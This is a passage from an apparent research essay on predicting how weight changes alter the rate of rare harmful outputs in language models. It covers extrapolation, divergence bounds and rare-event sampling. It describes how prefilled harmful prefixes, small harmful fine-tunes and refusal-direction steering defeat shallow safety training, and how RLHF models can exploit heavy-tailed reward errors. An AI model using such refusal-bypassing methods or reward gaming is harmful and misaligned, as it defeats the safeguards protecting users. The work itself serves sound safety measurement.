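The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus the token's probability, here 0.99, so each token has a score of 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. Every harmful answer contains all three tokens, so the log response is 3 × 0.495 = 1.485. The linear formula predicts a ratio of 1 + 1.485 = 2.49, little more than half the true ratio. Log-linear extrapolation applies the same slope to log P and predicts e^1.485 = 4.41. It does better because the effects of the three tokens multiply, while the linear formula adds them.

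The change in the harm rate also depends on which tokens are improbable. Suppose instead that the opening token has a probability of one in a million and the next two are then almost certain. P is still 10⁻⁶, and the fine-tune still raises all three logits by 0.5, but the harm rate rises by a factor of only 1.65, because the last two tokens can hardly become more likely. Two models with the same harm rate can therefore respond very differently to the same shift in their logits.

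In the original example, the change alters the opening of only about six in a thousand ordinary answers. The standard deviation of S over all answers, which is the square root of the Fisher information, is 0.05, but the average of S over harmful answers is thirty times that. The Cramér–Rao bound limits the log response to about 1/√P standard deviations of S, which is 1,000 standard deviations when P is one in a million. Dupuis and colleagues call this bound "rather useless" for rare events and derive a tighter one from the full distribution of S.

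S is far from Gaussian in this example. It is −0.005 for 99% of answers and close to 0.5 or more for the rest. If S were Gaussian, the bound would be √(2 log(1/P)) standard deviations, which is 5.3 when P = 10⁻⁶. That would limit the log response to 0.26, less than a fifth of its actual value. An estimate of the tail's response based on the mean and variance of S over ordinary answers could therefore be badly wrong. A developer can avoid this error by computing S on actual harmful answers.

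### Why the opening tokens may dominate

In many chat models, whether an answer is harmful depends largely on how it begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version of the same model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when it had to continue from "I apologize, but I cannot". The safety-trained models' share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as they were given more tokens of a harmful answer to continue from.

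Qi and colleagues also compared safety-trained and base models token by token along harmful answers, and found that the KL divergence between their next-token distributions was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment. In the decomposition, Hₜ changes most over the opening tokens, so a change in the weights has the most effect there.

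Fine-tuning can also change those tokens the most. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its distribution shifted far more at the start of its answers than further along. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. Both factors in the covariance, the token scores and the differences in later harm, were therefore large at the start of the answers.

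Two mathematical arguments suggest why training produces this pattern. Young argues that a penalty on harmful answers gives no training signal to tokens that come after the outcome is certain. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that once a refusal has begun, its continuation is nearly certain, and the probabilities of nearly certain tokens barely respond to changes in the weights. The same effect kept the ratio down to 1.65 in the second version of the three-token example.

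Young goes further and concludes that standard training cannot produce deep alignment. The decomposition is exact, but this conclusion also requires Hₜ to stop changing early, and the analysis of where training ends up assumes that each position has its own parameters. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, use the same weights at every position, so training aimed at the opening tokens can also change later ones.

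More recent work supports the view that an answer's opening matters in ordinary use. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) starts a greedy answer and compares its opening with a list of known refusal phrases. If the opening continues to match, the method keeps the greedy answer. Otherwise it discards that answer and samples normally. Across seven models at temperature 2, this preserved 98.3% of the refusals that greedy decoding would have given, compared with 91.9% under plain sampling.

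The decisive tokens can also come later in the output. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request, then a decision, and then its reply. The KL divergence between the trained and untrained models is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision.

Very rare harmful answers might also arise differently from common ones. Suppose a model fails to open with a refusal once in 100 million answers, but opens with a refusal and then complies anyway once in a million. Nearly all of its harmful answers then start with "I cannot", and the tokens that matter are the ones where it switches from refusing to complying. Qi and colleagues' measurements cannot rule this out, because they used supplied prefixes and fairly frequent failures. A developer who has a few harmful answers can average the token scores at each position to see which positions contribute.

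### Sampling is smooth, greedy decoding jumps

This all assumes that P has a slope. In some chaotic systems it has none, but in a language model sampled at a positive temperature, P varies much more smoothly with the weights. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer's final internal representation is a real-analytic function of its weights. Such a function has derivatives of every order and equals its Taylor series close enough to the point of expansion. The proof requires smooth activation functions, such as the widely used GELU.

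The harm rate P is also analytic in ε. The logits are a linear function of the final representation, and the softmax is analytic at any positive temperature, so each token probability is analytic in ε. Because the vocabulary is finite and answers have a maximum length, P is a finite sum of finite products of these probabilities. The linear formula therefore gives the true slope of P at ε = 0, but this doesn't establish how far from zero the linear approximation stays accurate.

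Real systems are not smooth everywhere. ReLU, a common activation function, has a kink at zero. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few sub-networks, and the selection can switch abruptly as the weights change. Many products also sample only from the most probable tokens, so a harmful token can go from impossible to possible when it enters that set. Rounding weights to 4 bits causes jumps if the rounding is redone at every ε, but the straight path from the original weights to one particular rounded copy is smooth.

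Under greedy decoding, by contrast, P jumps wherever the logits of the top two tokens cross. Suppose a refusal token leads a harmful token by Δ in logits, and the perturbation closes the gap at a rate g, so that the gap at size ε is Δ − gε. Under greedy decoding, the harmful token has probability 0 until ε reaches Δ/g, and probability 1 beyond that. If these are the only two candidates, sampling at temperature T gives it the probability

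1 / (1 + e^((Δ − gε)/T))

With Δ = 10, g = 0.5 and T = 1, increasing ε from 0 to 1 raises this probability by 65%. The greedy probability stays at zero until ε = 20. Lowering the temperature makes the sampled curve steeper around ε = 20, and in the limit T → 0 it becomes the greedy step.

Experiments with rounding errors show such steps in real models. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models with greedy decoding, varying only the type and number of processors and how many prompts they handled at once. Where two of these runs diverged, one gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Under sampling, the chance of "know" would have dropped by about three percentage points, but under greedy decoding it dropped from 1 to 0, which could change all the text that followed.

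Du and colleagues found that such flips depend mainly on how close the top two tokens are. They gave TinyLlama, a small chat model, 100 math problems in each of the two number formats, and 59 of the greedy answers differed between formats. The median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001 where the answers split, and about 5.9 at comparable points in answers that agreed. If a product decodes greedily, the slope of P is zero almost everywhere, so its developer should instead forecast the perturbation size at which a refusal token would lose its lead, which is roughly Δ/g.

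## How small must a change be for a tail prediction to hold?

A weight change that has little effect on a model's typical answers can have a large effect on its rare ones. Let X be an answer's harm margin, a number that measures how close the answer comes to being harmful. Suppose X follows a standard normal distribution over the model's answers, and the judge calls an answer harmful when X exceeds 5. The harm rate is then P = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 3.5 million. Now suppose a weight change moves the mean of X from 0 to δ without changing its spread.

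At δ = 0.2 the harm rate rises by a factor of 2.77, although typical answers hardly change. The old and new bell curves overlap by 92%, and someone guessing from one answer's margin which model wrote it would be right at most 54% of the time.

In this model the log-density is −(x − δ)²/2 plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to δ at δ = 0 is x, so the weight score is X itself. The log response is therefore the average of X among answers above the threshold, which is 5.19. The table compares the true ratio of new to old harm rate with three predictions. It also includes a threshold of 1, where 16% of answers are harmful.

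| Threshold | Shift δ | True ratio | Linear | Log-linear | Log P to second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.34 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.15 | 2.53 | 4.60 | 3.08 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.77 | 2.04 | 2.82 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 1 | 110 | 6.2 | 179 | 110 |

For the common event, the linear formula is only 2% off at δ = 0.2. For the rare event, it is 26% too low at the same shift, and at δ = 1 it predicts a sixfold rise when the true rise is 110-fold. Log-linear extrapolation is much more accurate in the tail at δ = 0.2, but it is less accurate at a threshold of 1 and δ = 1, where it is 46% too high and the linear formula is 20% too low.

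The linear formula can also fail for decreases. If a safety fix moves the mean by −0.2, the true ratio at threshold 5 is 0.35, and log-linear extrapolation also gives 0.35. The linear formula gives −0.04, which would imply a negative probability.

Engineers have long used a similar model to estimate how often a structure or a waste repository will fail. Their first-order reliability method replaces the true set of failures with everything beyond a flat boundary, so the failure probability becomes the probability that a normal variable crosses a threshold. Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2020), in *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models*, studied what happens when the computed margin is slightly wrong. For Gaussian inputs and a convex failure region, they proved that the error in the failure probability is at most proportional to the error in the margin times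 the first-order estimate of the probability. A bound on the absolute error already existed, but they considered it of limited interest for such small probabilities. The same applies to harm rates, since an absolute error of one in a million is as large as the rate itself when the rate is one in a million.

### Expanding the logarithm of the harm rate

The last column of the table comes from carrying the expansion of log P one step further. Write S′ for the second derivative of log p(y) with respect to ε. Since the first derivative of p is pS, the second is p(S² + S′). Adding these up over the harmful answers and dividing by P gives

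P′/P = E[S | harmful] and P″/P = E[S² + S′ | harmful]

The second derivative of log P is P″/P − (P′/P)². The mean of S² minus the square of the mean of S is a variance, so

log P(ε)/P(0) = ε E[S | harmful] + (ε²/2) (Var(S | harmful) + E[S′ | harmful]) + …

Log-linear extrapolation keeps the first term, ε times the log response, and drops the rest.

The variance measures how much harmful answers differ in their scores. It is never negative, so it can only make log P curve upward. As ε grows, the answers with the highest scores gain probability fastest and make up a growing share of the harmful answers, which raises the average score.

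The term with S′ measures how the scores change as ε changes, and it often has the opposite effect. If the logits change in proportion to ε, then S′ for each token is minus the variance of the logit slopes over the model's candidates for that position. This is a saturation effect, since a token that already has most of the probability has little left to gain. In a real transformer, the logits also change nonlinearly with the weights, which can increase or decrease S′.

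In the threshold model at 5, nearly all harmful answers lie just above the threshold, so the variance of S among harmful answers is only 0.03, while S′ is exactly −1. The sum is −0.97. At δ = 1, adding half of this sum lowers the predicted log P by 0.48, which reduces the predicted ratio from 179 to 110. In the earlier example of a harmful answer that opens with three unlikely tokens, log-linear extrapolation was almost exact because every harmful answer has the same score, making the variance zero, and S′ is only −0.007.

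The linear formula has a larger error because it drops more. Expanding P itself instead of log P gives

P(ε)/P(0) = 1 + εg + (ε²/2) (g² + Var(S | harmful) + E[S′ | harmful]) + …

where g is the log response. The extra g² is 26.9 in the threshold model, which dwarfs the −0.97 beside it.

Physicists found the same pattern in systems where noise occasionally drives a particle over an energy barrier. The probability of escape is roughly proportional to e^(−R/kT), where R is the height of the barrier. If R is much larger than kT, an outside force that lowers R by a few percent can multiply the probability many times. Dykman, Rabitz and colleagues showed in *Logarithmic susceptibility and optimal control of large fluctuations* that the logarithm of the probability is linear in the force over a broad range. They called the slope the "logarithmic susceptibility", and it is the counterpart of the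 log response. In the threshold model, R/kT corresponds to 5²/2 = 12.5, and a shift of 0.2 lowers it by 0.98, or 8%.

### When another route to harm takes over

Log-linear extrapolation can still fail badly if the model can produce harm in more than one way. Suppose that a weight change, with ε = 1 for the finished model, leaves 99% of the original model's harmful answers exactly as likely as before. The other 1% have a weight score of 10, and their log-probabilities rise linearly with ε. The log response is 0.1, so both formulas predict that the probability of harm rises by about 10%. The second-order formula predicts that it rises by a factor of 1.8. It actually rises by a factor of 0.99 + 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 221.

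A developer who looked at 50 harmful answers from the original model would have a 61% chance of seeing none of the kind that is about to become dominant. A low log response is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the harmful answers also have similar scores.

Dykman and colleagues describe a physical version of this problem. A system usually escapes along one most likely path, and an applied force changes the probability of escape through the work it does along that path. If the force favors a different path strongly enough, the most likely path switches and the escape rate follows a different slope, so a slope measured before the switch doesn't predict the rate after it. The team found such switches when they varied the shape or duration of the force.

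### A limit on the size of the change

Because of the g² term, the linear formula in practice needs ε times the log response to be well below 1 in absolute value. If log P is a straight line in ε, the formula is 9% too low when this product is 0.5, 26% too low when it is 1, and 59% too low when it is 2.

The criterion is easy to apply because the product is also the relative change that the formula predicts. A predicted rise of 10% may be accurate, but a threefold rise is inconsistent with the formula's assumption that the change is small. This limits the formula's usefulness, because it starts to fail at changes of about a factor of 1.5, roughly where OpenAI's simulated deployments became more accurate than a forecast of no change.

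Log-linear extrapolation only requires the second-order term in log P to be small. In the threshold model, its error stays within 10% up to a δ of about 0.45, compared with about 0.1 for the linear formula. At δ = 2.9, however, it predicts that every answer will be harmful, when the true harm rate is 1.8%. The range of δ over which it is accurate in a real model has to be measured.

The rarer the event, the smaller the change must be for the prediction to hold, but this limit shrinks slowly. In the threshold model, making an event a million times rarer roughly halves the allowed shift. The product of the shift δ and the log response reaches 1 at δ = 0.30 for an event with a probability of one in a thousand, and at δ = 0.16 for one in a billion.

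In *A self-consistent criterion for the range of validity of weakly driven processes*, Nazé (2026) proposes that linear response holds when the perturbation is much smaller than 1/√I, where I is the Fisher information. One test uses a Brownian particle in a trap that gradually stiffens. Linear response matched the exact calculation of the energy dissipated when the change in stiffness was 1% of 1/√I, but not when the change was equal to 1/√I.

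In the threshold model I = 1, so this criterion requires only that δ be well below 1, and a shift of 0.2 might pass. But for the tail prediction to hold, δ must be well below 0.19. The criteria differ because Nazé compares the shift in an average with the normal fluctuations of the quantity being averaged. For a yes/no event the standard deviation is about √P, which here is 1,900 times P, so the harm rate could rise a hundredfold and the change would still be small by comparison.

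If the changed weights already exist, no expansion is needed. The ratio P(ε)/P(0) exactly equals the average, over the original model's harmful answers, of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. Boffetta, Lacorata and colleagues, in *Relaxation of finite perturbations*, tested the corresponding formula on a noisy particle whose distribution is Gaussian in the middle with exponential tails. They gave the particle small and large kicks, and the statistics of the unkicked particle predicted the average response exactly in both cases. They warn that predicting the response to a large perturbation requires precise knowledge of the distribution's tails and good statistics on rare events, of which only the second is a problem for a language model.

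### What a small KL divergence allows

Developers often use KL divergence to track how far training has moved a model. It is a poor guide to the tail, because it averages the log-ratio of probabilities over all answers, and rare answers contribute very little to that average.

*Fluctuation-response inequality out of equilibrium* (Dechant and Sasa, 2018) derives a limit on how much any average can change at a given KL divergence, for perturbations of any size. The shift of δ = 0.2 has a KL divergence of 0.02. For an event that starts at P = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, the inequality allows the probability to reach about 0.25%, more than 8,000 times the original, but the actual shift raised it by a factor of 2.77. A better proof couldn't lower the 0.25% limit, because a change with a KL divergence of 0.02 would raise the harm rate that much if it moved probability into the harmful answers without changing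 the relative probabilities of the others.

The same weakness shows up in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a learned measure of quality, called a reward model, while penalizing its KL divergence from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that limiting the KL divergence is enough to guarantee good outcomes if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, but not if they are heavy-tailed. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can gain a very high score by giving a few extreme answers slightly more often, which barely increases the KL divergence. The open-source reward models tested in the paper appeared to be light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that their errors are too.

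### Bounding the log response without harmful answers

The criterion for the linear formula requires the log response, and estimating that directly requires harmful answers. Dupuis and colleagues, who call the log response of a rare event its "sensitivity index", wanted a bound on it that a modeler could compute once and apply to every event of a given rarity, without building a separate simulation for each.

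The standard limit, the Cramér–Rao bound, holds because the slope of P is the covariance of h and S, and a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. For a yes/no event the standard deviation of h is √(P(1 − P)). If σ is the standard deviation of S, then

|log response| ≤ σ √(P(1 − P)) / P ≈ σ/√P

Dividing by P to get the relative change leaves a factor of P^(−1/2), which grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. Like the KL bound, this bound has to cover a weight change that affects only the harmful answers, where S would be about 1,000σ on one answer in a million and almost zero on the rest. The variance alone cannot rule out this case, so a better bound has to use more of the distribution of S.

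Dupuis and colleagues use the cumulant generating function of the score:

H(α) = log E[e^(αS)], averaged over all of the model's answers

The derivatives of the cumulant generating function of S at α = 0 are the mean, the variance, and then measures of skew and tail weight, so the function describes the whole distribution. Large positive values of α give more weight to answers with high scores.

They derive their bound from a more general theory, but there is a shorter route. Take any α above 0. Because the exponential curves upward, e^(αg) is at most the average of e^(αS) among harmful answers. That average multiplied by P is the harmful answers' share of E[e^(αS)], so it cannot exceed the total. Therefore

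e^(αg) ≤ E[e^(αS)]/P

Taking logarithms and dividing by α gives

g ≤ (H(α) + log(1/P))/α

This holds for every positive α, so the best bound is the smallest value of the right-hand side over α. The same argument applied to −S limits how negative the log response can be.

If S is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then H(α) = α²σ²/2. The minimum lies at α = √(2 log(1/P))/σ, and the bound is

g ≤ σ √(2 log(1/P))

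At P = 10⁻⁶ this bound is 5.3σ instead of 1,000σ. It grows slowly as P falls, reaching only 6.4σ at P = 10⁻⁹. In the threshold model with a threshold of 5, where σ = 1, the bound is 5.49 and the true log response is 5.19. They are close because the harmful answers in this model are those with the highest scores, which is nearly the worst case. If harm were unrelated to the score, the log response would be zero but the bound would be the same.

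A bound like this could help screen proposed weight changes. Suppose the score for a change is Gaussian with σ = 0.01. Then no kind of answer with a probability of at least one in a million can have a log response above 0.053, whatever the judge counts as harmful. A developer could conclude, without having seen a harmful answer, that the change will hardly matter.

Dupuis and colleagues tested the bound on a Markov chain that moves at random between five positions. Their rare events were unusual values of the chain's average position over a long run. The bounds stayed close to the true sensitivities when the researchers varied the event and the chain's parameters. This is encouraging because a language model also generates its output one random step at a time. However, the cumulant generating function of a five-state chain can be calculated directly from a 5 × 5 matrix, and nobody can calculate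 it that way for a model that writes hundreds of tokens from a large vocabulary.

### Changes of finite size

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, develop a version of the bound for changes that are not infinitesimal. Let r(y) be the new probability of an answer divided by the old one. For every α above 1,

log P(ε)/P(0) ≤ (log E[r^α] + log(1/P))/α

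Dividing log E[r^α] by α − 1 gives the Rényi divergence of order α. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and higher orders penalize large ratios more heavily. Birrell and colleagues explain that the KL divergence controls only the mean of the log-ratio, which is enough for typical averages, but rare events require control of all the log-ratio's moments.

In the threshold model with δ = 0.2, the KL bound allows the harm rate to rise by a factor of more than 8,000. The extra information lowers that limit to 2.94 with the best choice of α, and the true factor is 2.77. For δ = 1, the lower limit is 147 and the true factor is 110. The KL bound can be tighter for common events, so Birrell and colleagues suggest computing both bounds and using the smaller.

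Dupuis and colleagues show that the bound also stops being useful once the KL divergence from the old model to the new one exceeds log(1/P), which is 13.8 for an event with a probability of one in a million. The divergence adds up over an answer's tokens, so at 0.1 per token it passes 13.8 after 138 tokens.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the KL penalty in RLHF with a Rényi penalty. They tested it on rewards they had made heavy-tailed and on attacks that used particular tokens to inflate the reward. In both cases, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced the extreme rewards and brought the learned reward closer to the true one. The experiments were about training, not forecasting, but they support the idea that the higher moments contain information about the tail that KL divergence misses.

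### The bound has a tail of its own

The new bound doesn't require sampling harmful answers, but H(α) depends on the rare answers with the highest scores. Dupuis and colleagues show that the best bound equals the average of S under a tilted distribution, in which each answer's probability is multiplied by e^(αS) and rescaled. At the best α, the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the original is log(1/P), the same as for the distribution of harmful answers. Estimating the bound is therefore a rare-event problem as difficult as sampling harmful answers.

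For a Gaussian score and P = 10⁻⁶, the tilted distribution is centered at 5.3σ. About one ordinary answer in 14 million scores that high, so such answers are even harder to find than the harmful ones.

Estimating H(α) from too few answers can also make the upper bound too low, so that the true response exceeds it. The estimated bound can't be higher than the highest score in the sample, because the formula approaches that score as α grows. Among 10,000 answers with Gaussian scores, the highest is typically about 3.8σ. If the harmful answers were the one in a million with the highest scores, the true log response would be 4.95σ, which is above the estimated bound.

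Assuming a Gaussian shape avoids the sampling problem but risks repeating the error in the three-token example, where the Gaussian bound fell far below the actual log response. The full cumulant generating function gives a bound exactly equal to that log response, because the harmful answers have the highest score. But computing it requires knowing the score of an answer that occurs once in a million.

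Dupuis and colleagues offer simpler bounds for scores with a known maximum b. Their Bernstein bound is b log(1/P) + σ√(2 log(1/P)). For any event with probability P below 37%, this is larger than b, so it is weaker than the fact that an average cannot exceed the maximum. Their Bennett bound is better and levels off at b as the event becomes rarer.

For a language model, the largest logit change gives a crude limit on how much an output's probability can change. If no logit moves by more than c, the probability of any token changes by a factor of at most e^(2c) at temperature 1, and these factors multiply across tokens. With c = 0.01, an outcome determined by the first ten tokens can become at most 22% more likely, however rare it was. Over 200 tokens, the limit is a factor of 55. But c has to hold for every text that could lead to harm, including texts the model almost never writes, and the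 largest change measured on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee that.

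## Do samples from the unperturbed model contain enough of the tail?

The log response and its bound both depend on answers the model almost never gives. A batch of N ordinary samples contains about NP harmful ones, so at P = 10⁻⁶, a batch of 10,000 has no harmful samples 99% of the time.

### An empty sample predicts no change

A developer can estimate the slope dP/dε from N samples by computing (1/N) Σ h(yᵢ)S(yᵢ). If the batch contains no harmful answer, every term is zero, so the estimate is zero for any proposed weight change. The usual standard error is also zero, because it is calculated from the spread of the terms. The result looks like an exact forecast of no change. The estimate of the log response becomes 0/0, which at least alerts the developer to the problem.

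About one batch in 100 contains a harmful answer, and usually only one. The estimate from that batch is S/10,000, about 100 times the true slope. These large errors balance the zeros on average, so the estimator is unbiased, but no single batch gives a usable estimate. Estimating P itself is similarly difficult, since a count of zero cannot be used to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out. Many weight changes barely affect the harm rate, so an estimate of "no change" will often be nearly right, and a developer might not notice the failure until a weight change affects the harm rate substantially.

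### How many samples are enough?

Suppose the scores of harmful answers have mean g and standard deviation s. The average over n harmful answers has a standard error of s/√n, so reducing that error to 10% of g requires n = 100(s/g)². If s equals g, the developer needs 100 harmful answers, which means 100 million samples at P = 10⁻⁶. The assumption that s equals g matters a great deal, because n grows with the square of s/g. The table applies the formula to earlier examples, with P set to 10⁻⁶ in each. For examples where one harmful answer is enough, the table instead gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of finding one.

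| Harmful answers | s/g | Harmful answers needed | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unlikely tokens | 0 | 1 | 3 million |
| Threshold model | 0.04 | 1 | 3 million |
| Spread equal to the mean | 1 | 100 | 100 million |
| Two routes to harm | 10 | 9,900 | 10 billion |

In the last case, ten billion samples would yield an accurate log response of 0.1, which still fails to predict the 221-fold rise.

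A hundred million answers of 200 tokens each total 20 billion tokens. Dorman and colleagues cite about 10¹⁵ tokens a month for Google's Gemini models, so 20 billion is less than a minute of Gemini's traffic. A large company could generate that many answers for one prompt, but a judge would have to read them all, and safety tests cover hundreds or thousands of prompts.

The judge's mistakes may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. At this harm rate, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 produces about 100 false positives for every harmful answer. If the false positives resemble ordinary answers, whose scores average zero, they will shrink the estimated log response to about 1% of its true value, which again looks like no change.

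### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling needs another model, the proposal, in which harmful answers are common. If q(y) is the probability that the proposal gives answer y, then

P = average of h(y) p(y)/q(y) over the proposal's answers

An answer that the proposal gives 1,000 times as often as the original model gets a weight of 1/1,000. The ideal proposal would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight p/q would then equal P, so one sample would be enough to find P. Building this proposal would require already knowing the tail, but a model with weakened refusals can come closer to it than the original model does.

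Angell and colleagues weaken refusals by activation steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it runs. They average the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, take the difference as a direction associated with refusing, and remove part of each activation's component along it. Removing more produces more harmful answers, but it also moves the proposal further from the original model, so the importance weights vary more and the estimate gets noisier.

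They limit this noise in two ways. They blend the steered model's next-token probabilities with the original's, and they let the steered model write only the first few tokens before the original model writes the rest. Tokens after the switch have the same probability under both models, so they don't affect the importance weight. Switching early suits models whose opening tokens largely decide whether an answer is harmful. They choose the settings on a tenth of the requests by minimizing an estimate of the KL divergence from the ideal proposal to the actual one.

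The method's estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. Angell and colleagues report an overall saving of 10 to 20 times and say 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, each tested with 20 leading but harmless questions.

These comparisons don't extend to probabilities as low as one in a million. A direct estimate from 10,000 samples is uncertain by roughly a factor of two when P is 10⁻³, and the comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling found nothing. The method still produces estimates far below the range these comparisons cover. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, it estimated 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. Importance sampling can also find no examples, and it estimated exactly zero for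 the same request on Qwen2.5-7B, although one paraphrase had an estimated rate of 0.14 on that model.

Some indirect evidence supports the method's rankings. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary samples from Llama-3.1-8B. The original wordings produced at least one harmful answer for 11% of requests, and the paraphrases that the method had rated worst did so for 61%.

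A proposal can also produce many harmful answers whose weights are very uneven. Statisticians measure this unevenness with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If one of 500 harmful answers has half the total weight and the rest share the other half equally, the effective sample size is about 4. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) trains its proposal model instead of steering it, and sets separate targets for the effective sample size of the whole batch and of the part inside the rare event. The effective sample size inside the rare event matters more for the log response, which averages only over harmful answers.

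### Editing and branching answers

Dorman and colleagues use transition path sampling, a technique chemists developed to study rare reactions. They choose a measurable property φ of the answer and aim to sample from a tilted distribution proportional to p(y)e^(−λφ(y)), where a negative λ favors high values of φ. The method repeatedly cuts the current answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts the result with a probability that depends on how φ has changed. The team ran it at ten increasing strengths of λ in each direction, then combined all the samples and solved for the unknown normalizing constants to recover the original distribution.

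They tested this on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories, and reading difficulty was one of the properties they measured. With about 400 million tokens each, path sampling reached probability densities orders of magnitude below those that direct sampling could measure. The distributions were strongly non-Gaussian. When the team doubled the length of the runs, a few estimates far out in the tail changed by nearly 100%, so they trust those estimates only to an order of magnitude.

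Many of the hardest texts to read repeated a fragment, as in a character named "Trurururu", rather than just using longer words, and the model gave some of them fairly high probabilities. Samples from nearer the middle of the distribution would not have suggested this, and rare harmful answers could also differ from what more typical samples suggest.

Tilting requires a property that changes gradually. A yes/no judge gives every harmless answer the same score, so it can't guide the search toward a harmful one. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother stand-in, such as a count of suspicious words.

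The log response requires less than this, because P cancels in the average over harmful answers. A developer who has one harmful answer could repeatedly regenerate its ending from a random point and accept each result only if the judge still flags it. With a correction for length, this would sample harmful answers in the right proportions, even with a yes/no judge. But the search may get stuck on one kind of harm. To reach a kind with a different opening, it would have to regenerate the whole answer and produce another harmful one, which has probability P.

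Other methods work on answers while the model is still writing them. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) extends many partial answers in parallel and repeatedly copies the promising ones. Ideally, it would choose which to copy using Hₜ, the chance that an answer will turn out harmful given its first t tokens. Nobody can compute Hₜ exactly, so the method learns a substitute.

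Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid this extra training in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They keep a fixed number of partial answers, each with a weight, and extend them with the original model. At set points they sort the partial answers into bins, then copy or drop answers until every occupied bin holds about the same number. The answers in a bin share its total weight equally. A bin with a thousandth of the weight might therefore get a tenth of the computation. They estimate P as the total weight of the finished harmful answers, and this estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins.

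The bins do affect the noise, and the best bins group partial answers with similar values of Hₜ. Early in an answer, Liu and colleagues group by the model's internal activations. Later they group by the judge's score, which is not very informative until there is enough text to judge.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on toxic stories from TinyStories-33M. For one prompt, about a million direct samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each run of each method used 14,336 samples. The gain in the last column is the number of samples direct sampling would need for the same precision, divided by the number the method used. They give no gain for the two competing methods, so the table's values for those come from applying their formula to the reported spreads.

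| Method | Mean estimate | Spread between runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 |

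A gain of about two is modest, and the other four settings did worse than direct sampling. The main benefit is fewer runs without a toxic story. With this budget, direct sampling would find none in 84% of runs, while the best weighted-ensemble setting found none in about 3%. But the spread between that setting's estimates is still 1.6 times the true probability. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 3.7 million samples, compared with 8 million for direct sampling.

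The gain of 0.6 for Angell and colleagues' method is far below the saving of 10 to 20 times they reported, but it was measured on a small story model, which is a very different target from a chat model that refuses. Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, in five runs of 1,024 samples each. In three categories of harm, the average weighted-ensemble estimate was off by 14%, 16% and 26%, and the average estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was off by 31%, 44% and 129%. This comparison is weak evidence about one-in-a-million events, because 1,024 direct samples would already contain about 27, 39 and 3 harmful answers in these categories.

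### When the prompt is the random part

These methods fix the prompt and look for rare answers, whereas Wu and Hilton draw prompts at random, decode greedily, and ask how often the model's top next token is a particular target. A failure that one prompt in a million always triggers has the same average rate as one that every prompt triggers once in a million samples, but a tester has to try many prompts to find the first and can find the second by sampling many answers to a single prompt.

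"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers and eight distributions of random prompts. For each combination, the paper used 4.3 billion prompts to obtain reference probabilities, then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so direct sampling would usually never produce the target token.

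Two of their methods search for prompts that produce the target token and then reweight them. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, extrapolates from the model's internal activations and doesn't need to find such a prompt. It records the activations just before the output layer for 65,536 prompts and splits each one into two parts that are uncorrelated across prompts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion synthetic activations. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token.

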